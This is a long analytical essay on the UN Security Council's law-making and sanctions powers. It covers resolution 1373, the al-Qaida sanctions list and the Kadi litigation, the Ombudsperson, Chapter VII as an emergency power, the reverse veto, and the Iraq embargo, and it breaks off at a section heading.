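Five months earlier, the European Union's highest court had found that a planned agreement to share booking data with Canada did not sufficiently protect travellers' rights. The Council required states to respect human rights when using the data, but set no limits on how long they could keep it or whom they could give it to. Many governments had no such system, and in 2019 the UN started a programme to help them acquire one.

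### Does the Charter allow it?

Few lawyers dispute that resolution 1373 was new. Marschik (2005) pointed out in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that when the Council set up tribunals, drew a border and administered territories in the 1990s, it did so each time to settle a particular conflict in a particular place. The duties resolution 1373 imposed in 2001 are general and abstract. Lawyers agree less about which other resolutions count as legislation. Hou (2023) includes resolutions on migrant smuggling, and Wang includes resolution 1422 of 2002, which shielded some peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court. Neither fits well, because the protection for peacekeepers lasted only a year at a time and the best-known smuggling resolution concerned only the sea off Libya.

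Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, welcomed the change in a 2002 article, *The Security Council Starts Legislating*. He thought treaty-making had fallen behind the problems governments faced, and that the new tool would be useful if the Council used it prudently. Some Council members evidently hoped to use it often. Before the vote on resolution 1540, the Council's president, Gunter Pleuger of Germany, said the Council would need to do more and more legislative work of this kind (quoted in Talmon 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislature*).

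Stefan Talmon defended the Council's power to legislate, within limits. He read Article 41 as broad enough to let the Council order states to pass laws, provided that the rules go no further than the threat requires. In his view, such legislation suits urgent problems that existing law does not cover, and it will work only if most states broadly agree with it.

Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers. On his reading, Article 39 concerns particular situations, which the Council can identify and eventually declare to be over. In 2001 the Council declared that any act of international terrorism is a threat, and imposed permanent rules even on countries with no connection to the September 11 attacks. Happold thought this upset the Charter's division of labour, under which a small executive deals with emergencies and states make general law by agreeing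 to it. In *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council* (2005), Elberling also thought such legislation exceeds the Council's powers.

Article 39 doesn't settle this. Its phrase "the existence of any threat to the peace" fits a specific crisis better, but "any" is a broad word and the Council has long read it broadly. Happold's argument about consent is stronger. A state can refuse a treaty or ratify it with reservations, but it can't do either with a Council decision. The permanent members are the exception, since each can veto a law it dislikes. For this reason, José Alvarez, an American international lawyer, worried that the Council would become a way for the most powerful state to make law for others without accepting new limits on itself.

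Defenders answer that treaties were too slow. Terrorists can move their money to whichever country has the weakest laws, so a treaty that many states ignore achieves little, and the financing convention had only four parties after almost two years. I find no good reply to this argument for acting in September 2001, but it is a weaker justification for duties with no end date. The convention entered into force in April 2002 and now has more than 180 parties, which closes most of the gap the Council filled. The argument was weaker for resolution 1540 even when it was adopted, because the permanent members had time to negotiate it for months.

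The other reply is that states have accepted what the Council did. They all reported to the Counter-Terrorism Committee. In 2006 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a global counter-terrorism strategy in which members resolved to carry out all the Council's resolutions on international terrorism. This is strong evidence that they regard resolution 1373 as binding, but much weaker evidence that they have given the Council a general power to legislate. Several of them denied this in the 2004 debate, and few governments would risk looking soft on terrorism by objecting on Charter grounds.

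Wang rejects the idea that the Council has acquired legislative power, but holds that resolutions 1373 and 1540 still bind states. He classes them as *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a legal power for something other than its intended purpose, rather than as acts outside the Council's powers. This matches how governments behave, though it is odd to call a resolution a misuse of power and still require every state to obey it. He also argues that the Council learned from the resistance to resolution 1540 and has largely stopped legislating in the past decade. Resolution 2396 is an awkward exception, because it turned mostly voluntary guidance for airlines and border agencies into binding requirements.

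### Governments that used the duties against dissent

Resolution 1373 mentions human rights only once, in a passage where the Council asks states to make sure asylum seekers have not taken part in terrorism. In January 2002 Greenstock told the Council that monitoring compliance with human rights law was outside his committee's mandate. Governments therefore had to show the committee that their terrorism laws were broad enough, but nobody on it was responsible for checking whether those laws went too far. A year later the Council declared that counter-terrorism measures must comply with human rights law, and the directorate has since employed human rights specialists.

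The UN's special rapporteurs on human rights and counter-terrorism, independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly, have documented what followed. The first, Martin Scheinin, warned in 2005 that when the committee pressed for strong laws without asking how they defined terrorism, governments could take that pressure as approval for laws that also covered peaceful conduct. In 2010 he agreed with Happold that the Council had exceeded its powers, and recommended replacing resolution 1373 and the al-Qaida sanctions with a single resolution outside Chapter VII.

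In 2012 his successor, Ben Emmerson, joined other UN experts in objecting to Ethiopia's use of its terrorism law to jail journalists. Emmerson visited Saudi Arabia in 2017. Its 2014 terrorism law covered acts that harmed the state's reputation, and he found that the authorities had used it against peaceful critics, writers and human rights activists.

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who held the post from 2017 to 2023, reported in 2019 that 66 per cent of the relevant letters rapporteurs had sent to governments about alleged abuses since 2005 concerned the use of security measures against civil society. The figure covers only complaints that reached her office and that it chose to pursue, so it doesn't measure the share of terrorism prosecutions worldwide that are abusive. But the letters went to governments in many regions, so it is hard to attribute the problem to a few bad laws.

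It is harder to say how much of this was caused by resolution 1373. Saudi Arabia and Ethiopia jailed critics long before 2001 and would surely have found other charges. The Council gave such governments an international duty to cite, and gave other countries a reason to cooperate with them. Resolution 2178 had a similar effect, as dozens of countries passed new laws on foreign fighters, some very loosely worded.

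Democracies also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. In November 2025 the United States designated what it called violent Antifa-aligned groups as foreign terrorist organisations, and before the 2026 anniversary its diplomats urged other governments to share information on the networks and funding of far-left groups, according to an editorial on VOA. Other governments are free to disagree because the Council has not given them a definition to apply.

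### The anniversary meeting of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the 9/11 attacks, the Council adopted a presidential statement. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members but create no new legal duties. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Council expressed concern about foreign fighters, the growing number of deaths and the use of drones against infrastructure and public places. According to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the Council also named cryptocurrencies among the new means of financing terrorism and said that military force and policing alone would not defeat it.

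The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said condemning terrorism is one of the few things the Council still does unanimously (Siasat, *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists*, 2026), but members had reportedly had tense talks over which groups to name in the text and what to say about technology. The Council had adopted presidential statements on terrorism in December 2022 and January 2025 (United Nations, 2025), so *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a report from the UN's news service reprinted by Global Issues, is wrong to call the text the first in five years.

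## Can courts protect people the Council has sanctioned?

Resolution 1373 lets governments decide whom to treat as a terrorist, but the Council's own list of people linked to al-Qaida does not. Every UN member must freeze the assets of the people listed and stop them from crossing its borders. Until 2010 nobody independent at the UN would hear their complaints, so several of them sued the governments that had carried out the sanctions. They won most of the important cases, and the Council changed its procedure, but it made the full change for only one of its lists.

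### How a name gets on the list

Resolution 1267 of October 1999 imposed sanctions on the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. In December 2000 the Council extended the asset freeze to bin Laden and his associates and told the sanctions committee to draw up a list of them. In January 2002, with the Taliban out of power, the Council dropped the link to Afghanistan, so the committee could list al-Qaida supporters anywhere in the world. In 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, and in 2015 it explicitly extended the regime to Islamic State, which the UN calls ISIL or Da'esh.

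Any UN member can propose a name for the sanctions list by sending the committee a statement of why the person counts as an associate of al-Qaida or Islamic State, for example because they raised money or found recruits for either group. The person need not have been convicted of a crime, or even charged with one. The name goes on the list if none of the fifteen committee members objects within ten working days, up from 48 hours in the early years. Members see only the evidence the proposing government chooses to share, which may be very little because much of it comes from intelligence services. The committee publishes a short summary of its reasons but can withhold the proposing government's name.

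People have no say until after the Council has listed them. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was reviewing these cases for the UN when he acknowledged that a listed person "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing" (*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, 2024).

On 26 March 2026, for example, the committee added Abd el Hamid Salim Ibrahim Brukan al-Khatouni, subjecting him to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). Banks everywhere must block a listed person's accounts, and nobody may give that person money. A government may release funds for food, rent or a lawyer, but it must first notify the committee, which can refuse. The measures have no end date, although the Council calls them preventive rather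 than punitive.

It was harder to get off the list than to be put on it. At first only a government could ask the committee to remove someone, and any one committee member could block the request. Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024) traces complaints about such procedures back to the 1990s, when the number of sanctions regimes grew. In December 2006 the Council created a Focal Point for Delisting, an office in the UN secretariat that listed people could write to directly, but it did little more than forward their letters to the governments concerned.

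### The Kadi case

Yassin Abdullah Kadi was a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. The United States suspected him of passing money to al-Qaida through a charity, which he denied. The committee listed him on 17 October 2001, and two days later the European Union added his name to a regulation that directly bound every bank in its member states. Kadi sued in December, arguing that the EU had taken away the use of his property without giving him a hearing or showing him any evidence.

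The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, ruled against Kadi in September 2005. It read Article 103 of the UN Charter as placing the Charter above even the treaties that created the EU. It reasoned that because the EU had no choice about whose money to freeze, reviewing the EU's regulation would mean reviewing the Council's resolution. The court held that it could do this only for breaches of jus cogens, which binds even the Council. It found none, because the freeze was temporary, it allowed for living costs, and Kadi could ask a government to raise his case at the UN. The judges conceded that he had no court to go to, but did not think jus cogens guaranteed him one.

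The European Court of Justice (2008) heard Yassin Kadi's appeal together with that of Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden, and annulled the EU regulation as it applied to both. The lower court had considered whether it could review the Council's decisions, but the higher court focused on the regulation. It held that no international agreement could exempt an EU regulation from the EU's own constitutional principles, so EU courts must fully review any regulation that implements a UN resolution for breaches of fundamental rights. The judges stressed that their ruling did not affect the resolution's standing in international law, and that the UN Charter lets states choose how to carry out the Council's decisions. This distinction between the regulation and the resolution is sound in theory, but a government whose regulation is void may have no lawful way to carry out the Council's order.

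After that, Kadi's complaint was easy to decide, because nobody had told him the evidence against him, so he could not answer it and no judge could test it. The court accepted that the EU could freeze assets without warning, to stop their owner moving them, and that security might justify keeping some material secret. But the EU had not given Kadi reasons even after the freeze. According to Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008), the court gave the EU three months to provide reasons before the annulment became final.

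The EU sent Kadi the committee's short summary, invited his comments and froze his assets again in November 2008. He sued again. In 2010 the General Court followed the 2008 judgment and ruled for him, though it said the judgment's critics had a point.

In July 2013 the higher court upheld this result and explained what evidence it expected. The EU must prove its reasons for a listing; the burden is not on the listed person. It need not produce its whole file, but at least one reason must have a solid factual basis. If the material is secret, the judges may read it without showing it to the person. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, and he had done so. The EU had only the committee's summary to rebut his answers.

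By then the UN had removed Kadi from its list, in October 2012. Under EU procedure, a ruling that annuls a regulation does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so his European assets stayed frozen until the UN delisted him, and the EU never disobeyed the Council despite the judgments in his favour.

### How other courts dealt with Article 103

Because the EU is not a member of the UN, its court could more easily treat the Charter as external law. Canada, Britain and Switzerland are members, so judges in cases against them had to handle Article 103 more carefully.

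Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, went to Sudan in 2003 to visit his sick mother. Sudan imprisoned him, and he says its officers tortured him. The committee listed him in 2006. Canada's police and intelligence service later reported that they had nothing against him, but the government refused him a passport, arguing that the travel ban stopped other countries from letting him through on his way home. He lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum for more than a year. In June 2009 Russel Zinn, a judge of Canada's Federal Court, called the listing procedure a denial of basic legal remedies and ordered the government to bring him back. Zinn avoided Article 103 by finding that his order did not conflict with the resolution. The resolution let countries admit their own citizens, and he reasoned that this permission would mean little if those citizens could not travel home.

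In *Ahmed*, decided in January 2010, the UK Supreme Court struck down the rule that automatically froze the assets of everyone on the 1267 list. Britain's highest court had decided in December 2007 that Article 103 put Council decisions above the European Convention on Human Rights, so the claimants could not rely on the convention, and the judges turned to domestic law. Ministers had made the rule under the United Nations Act 1946, without needing a vote in Parliament, and the judges held that the act's general wording did not allow ministers to cut off a person's access to a court. Parliament could still authorise this if it did so clearly. The listed claimants gained little in practice, because the EU's regulation also froze their assets.

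The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention and is separate from the EU, decided two Swiss cases. Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies, lived in Campione d'Italia, a tiny Italian enclave in Switzerland. Switzerland enforced the travel ban at its border, so he could hardly leave town for about six years. The ban continued to apply even though Swiss prosecutors had closed their investigation of him in 2005 for lack of evidence. In September 2012 the court accepted that the Council had expressly required the ban, but found that Switzerland had some latitude in applying it. For example, Switzerland could have promptly told the committee that the investigation had found nothing. The court saw no need to decide whether Switzerland's duties to the Council or under the convention prevailed, because Switzerland had not tried hard enough to reconcile them.

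The second case concerned a list of senior figures from Saddam Hussein's government, whose assets the Council had ordered states to hand over to a fund for Iraq. Khalaf al-Dulimi, whom the UN had described as head of finance for the Iraqi secret services, tried to keep his Swiss assets. The Swiss courts would only check that his name was on the list. In June 2016 the European court ruled by fifteen votes to two that this had denied him a fair hearing. The resolution did not expressly rule out judicial review, so the court presumed that it allowed national judges to make sure a listing was not arbitrary. This meant there was again no conflict to settle under Article 103. The court's reading was generous, since the resolution told states to transfer the assets immediately. The Council could expressly exclude review in future resolutions, although few governments would want to propose doing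 so.

### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009 the Council created the post of Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer for people on the 1267 list. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, could initially only set out the arguments for the committee, and any member could still block a removal. In June 2011 the Council made her recommendations harder for the committee to reject.

A petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson, with or without a lawyer. The Ombudsperson usually spends four to six months collecting information from governments, but can shorten this if the governments that proposed the listing support removing the name. Dialogue with the petitioner then normally takes two to four months and usually includes an interview in person. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report and a recommendation. The test is whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the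 listing today, so someone who once worked for al-Qaida can succeed by showing that they have left it. Malanjum stressed that this is not a review of the original decision.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing it, the name comes off after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. Malanjum presented his report on Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, on 23 December 2024, and the committee delisted Dumont sixty days later. The procedure took almost fourteen months. By November 2022, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2022), the committee had never overridden a recommendation to delist, and no member had referred one to the Council.

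By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 had completed the process. Of these, 72 succeeded and 33 failed, as Malanjum reported in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente* (2025). The successful petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The office had counted 68 successes and 25 failures in November 2022, so only four of the next twelve petitions succeeded. The strongest cases may have come first, and twelve petitions are too few to show that the review has become stricter.

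The Ombudsperson cannot make governments hand over evidence. In two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven states did not reply. Many listed people also seem not to know that the office exists, which may explain why it received no new petitions between April and September that year. Since 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the full report on their case, instead of only a summary as before.

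Malanjum said in 2023 that nobody had tried to influence his recommendations, but that the office's contracts and structure did not fully guarantee its independence (Office of the Ombudsperson (2023)). He worked on a consultant's contract that depended on the UN's budget. During the UN's cash shortage he had to cancel a trip to interview a petitioner, which delayed the case by two months. His term ran until February 2027 (United Nations, *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024)), but in March 2025 he resigned, effective that October. The European Court of Justice had held in 2013 that the Ombudsperson did not give listed people effective judicial protection.

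### Did the courts force the Council's hand?

The dates suggest that court rulings pushed the Council to reform. It created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after Kadi's first victory and strengthened the post nine months after his second. In the 2009 resolution, it took note of "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to the sanctions. Switzerland and a group of like-minded governments had also been lobbying for an independent review for years, but lobbying alone had produced only the Focal Point. The permanent members probably gave way because they feared that their sanctions would become unenforceable in Europe.

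Critics answer that Article 103 is useful only if every country obeys the same orders. If a European court can set aside a Council measure for violating European principles, courts elsewhere can do the same based on their own, and money will move to the countries whose courts are most willing to do so. The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca argued in 2010 that the European Court of Justice had set a poor example by relying on the EU's own constitutional order when it could have used human rights law common to all UN members. Governments also worried that they would have to reveal intelligence in foreign courts or stop proposing people for sanctions.

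These are reasonable fears, but the judgments have so far caused little open disobedience. The EU kept Kadi's assets frozen throughout, and Zinn claimed to be following the resolution. The African states that decided in 1998 to stop applying the sanctions on Libya defied the Council more directly than any of these judges did.

### Other lists, and a president's removal

Most of the successful lawsuits concerned the 1267 list, and only people on that list can use the Ombudsperson. The Taliban lost access when the Council moved them to a separate list in 2011. People sanctioned under other regimes, such as those for Libya, North Korea or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have never had access and can apply for removal only through the Focal Point or a government.

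In July 2024 the Council tried to narrow this gap with resolution 2744, which Malta and the United States drafted and all fifteen members supported. The Council told every sanctions committee except the 1267 committee to revise its guidelines to fit a stronger Focal Point, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024). The Focal Point, which used to mainly pass on letters, is to gather information and communicate with petitioners. But there is no sixty-day rule, so one committee member can still block a removal. The new procedures begin only once the Secretary-General appoints someone to the post, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*.

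A person with enough support on the Council can avoid these procedures. In 2013 the committee listed Ahmed al-Sharaa, then the leader of al-Qaida's branch in Syria. In December 2024 he led the rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and became president. On 6 November 2025 the Council removed him and his interior minister from the list in resolution 2799, with fourteen votes in favour and China abstaining. Delegates widely welcomed the lifting of obstacles to Syria's economic recovery, according to the Maltese Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*.

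The United States had drafted the resolution, and al-Sharaa visited the White House four days after the vote. In the committee, China could have stopped his removal from the sanctions list by objecting, but in the Council it would have had to cast a public veto. Al-Sharaa might well have passed the Ombudsperson's test, because he had broken with al-Qaida in 2016, but the Council removed him without asking for a review.

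## Is Chapter VII an emergency power, and how do its measures end?

The Council imposed sanctions on Ahmed al-Sharaa without a trial and lifted them without a review because Chapter VII gives it wide discretion when it believes peace is at risk. National constitutions often give a president or cabinet similar discretion in a war or disaster. France adopted the first modern provisions of this kind in 1795, and lawyers have argued ever since about how to stop governments from abusing them. Schott (2008), in *Chapter VII as Exception*, proposed applying the lessons of that debate to the Council.

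### How the Charter compares with national constitutions

About 90 per cent of constitutions now contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a study of 351 past and present constitutions. In 2017, 81 per cent of countries with such provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, but 56 per cent of emergency constitutions required another body, most often parliament, to approve the declaration. The Council makes its own declaration, the Article 39 determination, and needs no other body's approval. But its voting rule makes a declaration harder than it is for a president who can decide alone. "Threat to the peace" is a vague ground, but about a quarter of emergency constitutions also allow a declaration on a vague ground, "general danger".

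A national government that declares an emergency can usually act through its own police and army. The Council chooses its own measures but relies on governments to carry them out. The Austrian philosopher Hans Koechler (2018) likens the permanent members to the sovereign in the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, because they decide both whether an emergency exists and how to meet it. The comparison is a little strained because Schmitt was thinking of a ruler who could act alone, while the permanent members must avoid one another's vetoes and win at least four votes from elected members.

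The greatest difference is how long the powers last. In the Roman Republic, emergency powers lapsed after six months. By 2017, 35.9 per cent of constitutions set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from just under 19 per cent in 1979. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, has proposed requiring a larger parliamentary majority for each extension, so that an ever smaller minority could end the emergency. The Charter sets no time limit. If a resolution sets none either, a single permanent member can keep its measures in force against the wishes of everyone else, which is almost the opposite of Ackerman's plan.

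National governments also face some review, though it often fails. France's parliament can impeach a president who oversteps emergency powers. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1866 that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open, but in 1944 it upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast. No court has a general power to review the Council. The General Assembly receives the Council's annual report but can't overturn its decisions.

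Both national emergency powers and Chapter VII can override ordinary law. In 2017, 69 per cent of countries had constitutions that allowed the government to suspend rights during an emergency, and by 2010 almost 26 per cent protected certain rights from suspension. Human rights treaties let states restrict some rights only where strictly necessary to meet a threat to the nation, as Criddle and Fox-Decent (2010) explain in *Human Rights, Emergencies, and the Rule of Law*. The Charter has no equivalent test, and under Article 103 the Council's orders override other treaties. Jus cogens, which covers few rights, is the nearest thing to a list of rights that the Council must respect.

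### When emergency powers become permanent

In *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen describes Chapter VII as "akin to an emergency constitution", which few international organisations have. He concedes that neither the Council's members nor most scholars see it that way. By his definition, an organisation uses emergency powers when it takes on new functions, encroaches on the rights of those it governs, and justifies both by necessity.

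Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the Council exceeded even its accepted emergency powers when it began to legislate with resolution 1373. The shock of the September 11 attacks meant the permanent members hardly had to justify this. He quotes Andrés Franco, deputy ambassador of Colombia, which was then an elected member: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

An international organisation's emergency powers can outlast the crisis, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet, or opponents can force the organisation to give some of them up, which he calls a rollback. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of his 2019 book, he explains that the outcome usually depends on whether those who gain from the powers or those who lose from them convince the wider membership and public. Each side's chances depend on whether the crisis still seems grave,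 whether the measures seem to work, and how badly they damage widely accepted rights.

He found that the Council's law-making became normal, while its power to list terrorism suspects shrank. When members debated resolution 1540 in 2004, fear of terrorism was still high and the draft seemed to infringe only the rights of states, so objectors persuaded few governments that did not already agree with them. The listing power shrank between 2006 and 2012, when public fear had faded and the Council was punishing individuals who had no legal remedy. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their influence can't explain why only one shrank.

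Members of the World Health Organization have also responded in different ways to its emergency actions. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, it issued travel warnings without a mandate, and its members later made many of the new powers permanent. After critics attacked its handling of swine flu, its members restricted its authority.

Kreuder-Sonnen probably gives too little weight to whether opponents could go to court. Yassin Kadi could ask a European court to annul the regulation that froze his money, and the judges did not have to win over public opinion first. Pakistan and India had no court that could annul resolution 1540. Access to a court explains the Council's two cases as well as his account does. The rollback was also limited, since people on other sanctions lists still have no Ombudsperson.

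### Emergency rule in national law

The way states used the Council's law-making seems to weaken the claim that it infringed only the rights of states. In 2006 the American legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argued that the Council's counter-terrorism duties had spread emergency rule into national law, creating an "international state of emergency". The Council gave orders to governments, and ministers and security officials drafted the laws and wrote the reports to the Counter-Terrorism Committee. They could tell parliament and the courts that international law required these laws. In this way, executives in many countries simultaneously gained power over the institutions meant to restrain them.

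A government that uses ordinary legislation to widen its powers to detain or watch people need not declare an emergency, so it avoids the time limits and parliamentary approval that its constitution may require for one. Kreuder-Sonnen cites Scheppele's finding that the consequences were worst in smaller developing countries, where governments used the duties against domestic opponents. This is consistent with his account of 2004, because the damage appeared in national courts and prisons, and many people would have blamed their government rather than the Council.

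Scheppele's argument applies best to countries that had little terrorism law before 2001. It applies less well to Britain, which had passed a broad Terrorism Act in 2000, and to the United States, which largely wrote its own policy into resolution 1373.

In *Security Council activism in the "war on terror"*, the American political theorist Jean Cohen (2012) objects to the Council acting as both legislator and executive. When it legislates, the same fifteen governments write a general rule, judge whether a country has broken it, and decide on the sanctions. Democracies divide these tasks partly so that nobody can write a rule aimed at a particular opponent and then enforce it. Cohen considers the Council's law-making a usurpation of authority, although the Council was careful to present it as an ordinary use of Chapter VII.

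Cohen (2014), in *Constitutionalism beyond the State*, also starts from the fact that states disagree deeply about justice and legitimate government. Law that a small body makes for everyone leaves little room for such disagreement.

So far the Council has made little use of the combination Cohen fears, since it has not punished states merely for failing to legislate. The problem may also be limited to counter-terrorism policy, where Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, in *Which post-Westphalia*, found an authoritarian "sub-order". They found early signs of constitutional restraint elsewhere in the UN's security system.

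### The reverse veto

The veto can also stop the Council from ending a measure it has started. The American international lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

Suppose the Council imposes an arms embargo on a country at war and sets no end date. Ten years later the war is over, and fourteen of the fifteen members want to lift the embargo. They need a new resolution, which takes nine votes and no veto. The resolution passes if the one member voting against it is an elected member, but if that member is permanent, the resolution fails and every state in the UN must go on enforcing an embargo that only one Council member still supports.

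If the original resolution had instead run for one year at a time, the member that wants to keep the embargo would need nine votes to renew it and would get one. The embargo would end, and that member couldn't use its veto to save it, because a veto can only block a draft resolution.

Caron wrote while the Council had Iraq under an embargo. The ban on Iraqi exports was to last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so either the United States or Britain could keep it in place with a veto.

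Governments sometimes stop applying sanctions before the Council votes to end them. On 12 December 1979, when a British governor took charge in Rhodesia, Britain declared that the reason for the sanctions had gone and its duty to apply them had ended. African states protested that only the Council could lift the sanctions. It did so nine days later, so nobody had to settle the argument. A weaker country without a powerful ally would take a larger risk by doing the same.

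Caron suggested that a resolution imposing a measure could also set an easier voting rule for ending it, such as allowing any nine members to lift an embargo, with no veto. One objection is that Article 27 already fixes the voting rule and a resolution can't change it. But the permanent members would have accepted the condition in advance, and the later vote would only establish that it had been met. The Council has preferred expiry dates.

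### Expiry dates and the measures without them

The Council began to put time limits on sanctions in 2000, when several members were unhappy about the open-ended embargo on Iraq. In May that year it imposed a twelve-month ban on arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. The two countries signed a peace agreement in December, and the Council let the ban lapse the following May. In July 2000 it imposed an eighteen-month ban on imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, except those the country's government had certified.

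The Council has since set expiry dates for sanctions concerning the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, among others. In 2023 it set one for the sanctions on Sudan's Darfur region, which had been open-ended for almost two decades. Supporters of these sanctions must therefore find enough votes each time they come up for renewal. In May 2025 the Council renewed the arms embargo on South Sudan with nine votes in favour and six abstentions, so the embargo would have expired if one more member had abstained.

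When sanctions have an expiry date, any permanent member can end them by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023, thirteen Council members voted to renew travel bans and asset freezes on people who had obstructed a peace agreement in Mali. China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft, so the sanctions expired. Mali's military government, which was employing Russian mercenaries, had asked for them to end. The panel of experts also lost its mandate, just after it had reported abuses by Malian forces and their foreign partners.

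Several important resolutions still have no end date:

- the law-making resolutions on terrorism, foreign fighters and weapons of mass destruction (1373, 1540, 2178 and 2396);
- the sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State, and the separate list for the Taliban;
- the sanctions on North Korea;
- the arms embargo on Libya that the Council imposed in 2011.

The Council dropped the time limit on its measures against al-Qaida. The measures of December 2000 ran for a year, but those that replaced them in January 2002 provided only for a review, after which they would continue unless the Council voted to end them. The Council also deliberately built the reverse veto into the snapback procedure for Iran, under which a permanent member could bring back UN sanctions by blocking a resolution to keep them lifted.

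### Is the veto enough of a check?

Defenders of the Council reply that its critics use the wrong comparison. The Charter's drafters wanted a political body that could act quickly, and they limited it by requiring the great powers to agree. On this view, the Council doesn't need a court or a time limit, because governments as different as those of China and the United States will seldom agree to abuse the same power. The Council's restraint before 1990 supports this view.

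The argument helps explain why the Council rarely starts a measure, but it is much weaker as a justification for letting measures continue indefinitely. When a measure has no end date, ending it takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The veto also does little to protect people outside the Council. Permanent members use it to protect their own interests and those of their friends, and in 2001 none of them had an interest in stopping resolution 1373. A Saudi businessman with frozen accounts or an Ethiopian journalist in prison could not count on any of the five to object.

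Expiry dates make the defenders' argument more convincing, because a measure then continues only if all five permanent members keep tolerating it. The drawback is that one of them can end a measure to protect a client government, as Russia did for Mali. For sanctions on a country, that drawback seems acceptable. A coercive measure ought to need continuing support, and supporters who lose a vote can still impose their own sanctions, whereas a government has no lawful way to leave an open-ended UN embargo.

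It is harder to decide whether the law-making resolutions should expire. If resolution 1373 expired, the treaty on terrorist financing would still bind most states to the resolution's central duties. No single treaty covers the same ground as resolution 1540, and if that resolution needed renewal, a permanent member that had fallen out with the others could end it with a veto.

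## What did the sanctions on Iraq achieve, and at what human cost?

The embargo that the Council imposed on Iraq over its occupation of Kuwait lasted until May 2003, more than twelve years after the occupation ended. Saddam Hussein gave up his weapons partly to escape the sanctions, which their defenders credit with disarming him. The embargo also helped to impoverish the country, though the critics' figure of half a million child deaths from the sanctions is almost certainly wrong.

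### A ceasefire with conditions

On 3 April 1991 the Council set out the terms of the ceasefire in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991). Iraq had to let international inspectors destroy or remove its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to hand over material usable in nuclear weapons and accept long-term monitoring. It had fifteen days to declare these weapons and materials.

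The Council kept the embargo in place to make Iraq comply, but set different conditions for ending its two halves. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a plan for compensating victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The ban on selling goods to Iraq had never covered medicine. The Council now also exempted food, as long as the seller notified the sanctions committee, and other essential civilian supplies, if no committee member objected. It would review the rest of this ban every sixty days under a very broad standard, "the policies and practices of the Government of Iraq".

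The United States could use its reverse veto to keep the sanctions in place, and it made the conditions for lifting them even harder to meet. In March 1997 its Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said she disagreed with governments that wanted to lift the sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. If Saddam believed her, he had less reason to be open with the inspectors.

### The inspectors

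The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency with its nuclear programme. Iraq declared its sites, and the inspectors checked them and chose others to visit. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments. They supervised the destruction of weapons and factories, then put cameras and sensors in plants that could have civilian or military uses.

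Iraq hid part of its arsenal. In 1991 it also secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons without keeping proper records, so it later could not prove that they were gone. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had concealed missiles, but said it had destroyed them by the end of 1991. The claim seems to have been true, but the inspectors could not confirm it, and the admission made them more suspicious.

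In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM, which left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Reports that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Saddam's government then destroyed what trust remained. A year later, in resolution 1284, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees. The Council offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated, but Iraq refused.

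Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC's inspectors until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They found no stockpiles, and in March 2003 Iraq began destroying a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. The inspectors left later that month, shortly before the invasion.

### Oil for food

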